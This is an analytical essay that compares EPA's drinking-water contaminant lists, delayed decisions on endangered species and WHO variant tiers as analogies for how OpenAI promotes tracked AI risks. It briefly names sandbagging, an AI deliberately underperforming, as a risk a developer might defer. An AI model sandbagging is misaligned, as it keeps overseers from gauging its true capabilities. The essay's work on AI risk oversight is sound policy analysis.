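| List | Entries | Final decisions | Decisions to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1998) and second (2005) | 60 and 51 | 20, in 2003 and 2008 | 0 |
| Third (2009) | 116 | Perchlorate in 2011, four others in 2016 | 1 |
| Fourth (2016) | 109 | 8, in 2021 | 2 |
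| Fifth (2022) | 81 | 9, in 2026 | 0 |

The advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) counted 209 different chemicals and chemical groups on the lists since 1998. Only PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals in the PFAS family, had led to final limits, according to PEER's *EPA’s “Historic Action” to Curb Microplastics in Drinking Water Meaningless* (2026).

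PEER overstates when it says that none of the listed chemicals is currently regulated. It assumes water systems must meet the two limits by 2031, but the existing deadline is 2029. EPA had proposed the 2031 date but had not made it final by November 21, 2026, according to *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026). PEER's count also omits the limits EPA set in 2024 for other PFAS.

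EPA may promote few of the substances it lists partly because it finds many of them harmless at the levels people drink, and partly because it lacks data on others. In the 2026 round, it started with 81 entries, found enough data to examine 35 more closely, tested 14 against the legal conditions and decided on nine. It rejected all nine. For each, at most 0.2% of the water systems in its monitoring data had a reading above the level of health concern. Most of the other entries dropped out because too little was known about their effects or how common they were.

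In *Safe Drinking Water Act* (2011), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had picked contaminants for its 2003 and 2008 decisions because data was available, although the law required it to pick those of greatest public health concern. For nine contaminants, EPA had relied on tests that could not detect them at the level where they became a health risk. EPA later used more sensitive tests and explained its decisions better. GAO had also recommended a coordinated way of collecting the missing data, but it eventually closed that recommendation as "not implemented".

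An agency that must decide on some items each cycle does make decisions, but it can choose the easy ones. An AI developer under a similar duty might decide on the risk it understood best and leave sandbagging for another year.

Unlike OpenAI's rules, EPA's include a way to fill gaps in the data. EPA can require water systems to test for up to 30 unregulated contaminants every five years. In the rounds used for the 2026 decisions, every system serving more than 10,000 people had to test, along with a sample of 800 smaller ones. But EPA chooses which contaminants to include. It put microplastics on its draft sixth list in April 2026, then left them out of its proposed monitoring rule in June (Willson, 2026, *EPA punts on microplastics in tap water monitoring rule*). Seven governors had petitioned EPA to include them, and fifteen attorneys general repeated the request in the Illinois Attorney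 General's *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026). If EPA keeps to its proposal, microplastics could reach the next round of decisions without the national data that EPA usually relies on.

### Perchlorate, from no to yes and back again

Perchlorate is an ingredient of rocket fuel and fireworks. It can stop the thyroid gland from taking up iodide, which may harm the development of fetuses and infants. EPA put it on the first list in 1998 and still has no final limit for it.

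| Date | What happened | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | EPA made a preliminary decision not to regulate | An instruction from a senior EPA official |
| February 2011 | EPA decided to regulate | Another look at the evidence after public criticism |
| February 2013 | EPA missed its deadline to propose a limit | |
| June 2019 | EPA proposed a limit and asked whether to drop the plan | A lawsuit and court order |
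| July 2020 | EPA withdrew its 2011 decision | New health modelling and data on how common perchlorate was |
| May 2023 | A federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal | Another lawsuit |
| January 2026 | EPA proposed a limit of 20, 40 or 80 micrograms per litre | The court's ruling |
| May 2027 | Final limit due | A court-approved settlement |

The 2008 perchlorate decision departed from EPA's usual process. Staff normally advise the agency's head of water policy, but GAO found that this time the official told staff to prepare a decision against regulation. The instruction followed an agreement between senior officials at EPA and other federal agencies, and EPA left that agreement out of the public record. The Department of Defense and NASA both use perchlorate. EPA scientists who ran one of the main analyses disagreed with the agency's account of the findings.

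The legal deadline had little effect until the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued to enforce it in 2016. NRDC won an order requiring EPA to set a final limit by 2020. EPA instead withdrew its decision to regulate, and NRDC sued again. According to NRDC, two of the three appeal judges held that EPA had no power to withdraw such a decision, and the third rejected EPA's reasons for withdrawing it.

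It is less clear that the public has benefited. EPA's *Perchlorate in Drinking Water* reports that perchlorate levels had fallen since 2011, and that the agency's 2022 review, under a new administration, found the withdrawal scientifically sound. When EPA (2026) proposed the new limit, it said that the benefits would not justify the costs and that it was acting because the court required it to.

The ruling may also make EPA slower to decide to regulate. Before 2023, the agency believed it could reverse such a decision if closer study showed little benefit. Now that it can't, EPA is considering studies of benefits and treatment methods before it decides. A developer that could never return a fully tracked risk to its waiting list would have the same reason to hesitate before moving one off the list.

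EPA acted faster on PFOA and PFOS than on perchlorate once it had decided to regulate them. It listed the two chemicals in 2009 and did not decide to regulate them until March 2021, but it then proposed limits within weeks of the 24-month deadline and made them final in April 2024. Perchlorate had the same deadlines after 2011, so the deadlines alone cannot explain the difference.

EPA is now trying to undo its 2024 decisions on the other PFAS, without arguing that the chemicals are safe. EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026) argues that the agency broke the law by proposing the limits together with its preliminary decisions to regulate. EPA now reads the law as requiring two rounds of public comment, one after the other. Vargas (2026), in *EPA’s Proposal to Remove Drinking Water Standards for Four PFAS*, warns that this could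 slow every future promotion. The Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* reports that the appeals court refused in January 2026 to strike down the limits without a full hearing, and heard the case in September.

### Species that qualify but have to wait

Unlike most of EPA's listed contaminants, which still need evidence, candidate species under the US Endangered Species Act have already met the test for protection. When someone petitions the Fish and Wildlife Service to protect a species, the agency can find that protection is "warranted but precluded", meaning the species qualifies but more urgent cases come first. The agency must also show that it is making expeditious progress on those other cases.

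A candidate gets none of the Act's main protections while it waits. The agency has to monitor it, can protect it at once in an emergency, and must reconsider the finding every year, but the Act doesn't limit how many times the agency can repeat the same finding. Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald (2016) studied species that gained protection between 1974 and 2014 and found a median wait of about 12 years, though the Act's timetable allows about two. Their figure includes species that never received a "precluded" finding, and Greenwald worked for one of the groups that sued the agency over delays.

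In 2011 the agency settled with two of those groups, WildEarth Guardians and the Center for Biological Diversity. It agreed that by September 2016 it would either propose protection for each of the 251 species then on its candidate list or find that the species no longer needed it. By the end of 2016 the list was down to about 30 species.

Some species left the list without protection. The agency found in 2010 that the greater sage-grouse, a bird of the western states, qualified for protection, but concluded in 2015 that new conservation plans had made it unnecessary. The settlements therefore required the agency to make decisions but left the outcomes open. They also suggest that a yearly review, which is all OpenAI promises for its framework, does little if the reviewer can renew the wait indefinitely.

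### Coronavirus variants and a working way down

The definitions the WHO adopted in 2023 set out when a coronavirus variant moves up from one category to the next. A variant under monitoring has genetic changes that may affect how the virus behaves and shows early signs of spreading faster than its rivals, but its effects are still unclear. It becomes a variant of interest when its mutations are known or expected to affect the virus's behavior and it is gaining ground in more than one world region, or when there are other signs of an emerging global risk. It becomes a variant of concern if an expert assessment also finds that it causes worse disease, seriously strains health systems or greatly weakens vaccines' protection against severe illness.

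Uncertainty is enough to put a variant on the lowest tier, and the WHO can promote it very quickly. It placed Omicron under monitoring on November 24, 2021, and made it a variant of concern two days later, before anyone knew how severe the disease would be. (The definitions then in force were easier to meet.)

The WHO's experts decide whether to move a variant down by considering its share of sequenced samples over time and in different places, any other risk factors, and whether it still affects efforts to control the disease. The WHO moved Alpha, Beta and Gamma to a list of previously circulating variants in March 2022, and Delta that June. It moves a variant down when its experts judge that the added danger has passed, whereas under OpenAI's criteria a risk could lose full tracking because it had become harder to measure. The WHO's method has a similar weakness, since countries that sequence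 fewer samples can miss a variant, but using shares instead of raw counts reduces the problem.

### What made listed items move

| List | What usually started a decision | What moved stalled items |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water contaminants | The five-year duty, mostly for contaminants with good data | Lawsuits, in the case of perchlorate |
| Candidate species | Outside petitions | Court settlements with a date for every species |
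| Coronavirus variants | New sequencing and health data | No comparable backlog |

New data was most effective at the WHO, which received it constantly and could act on it without a long legal process. For the two American lists, deadlines mattered most when they applied to a named item and outsiders could sue over them. The EPA's duty to decide on five contaminants doesn't specify which, so the agency was able to pass over difficult ones for decades. Petitions helped species because the agency responsible must answer them by law, but the governors' petition has not yet got microplastics into the monitoring programme.

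These three lists are well documented but are not a representative sample. EPA's 1% is not a forecast for AI, because EPA considers a broad set of candidates and expects to reject many of them, while OpenAI chose only five categories, three of which came from risks it had once fully tracked.

The two American agencies act under laws that let outsiders sue them for missing a deadline. Outsiders can't bring a similar case to make OpenAI promote a Research Category, because OpenAI has set no deadline for doing so. If it wrote one into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state might be able to enforce it. The WHO is a closer match in that it can't compel governments to act on its tiers, but it has a public mandate and doesn't sell what it classifies. EPA's limits place the burden on water systems, whereas an AI developer that promotes a risk takes on the burden itself, so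 it has more reason to delay.

OpenAI also faces fewer obstacles, since its chief executive could promote a risk to full tracking tomorrow without public comments or a court's approval. Speed also matters more for AI, because OpenAI's models became much better at hacking between February and September 2026, while perchlorate is no more toxic now than it was in 1998.
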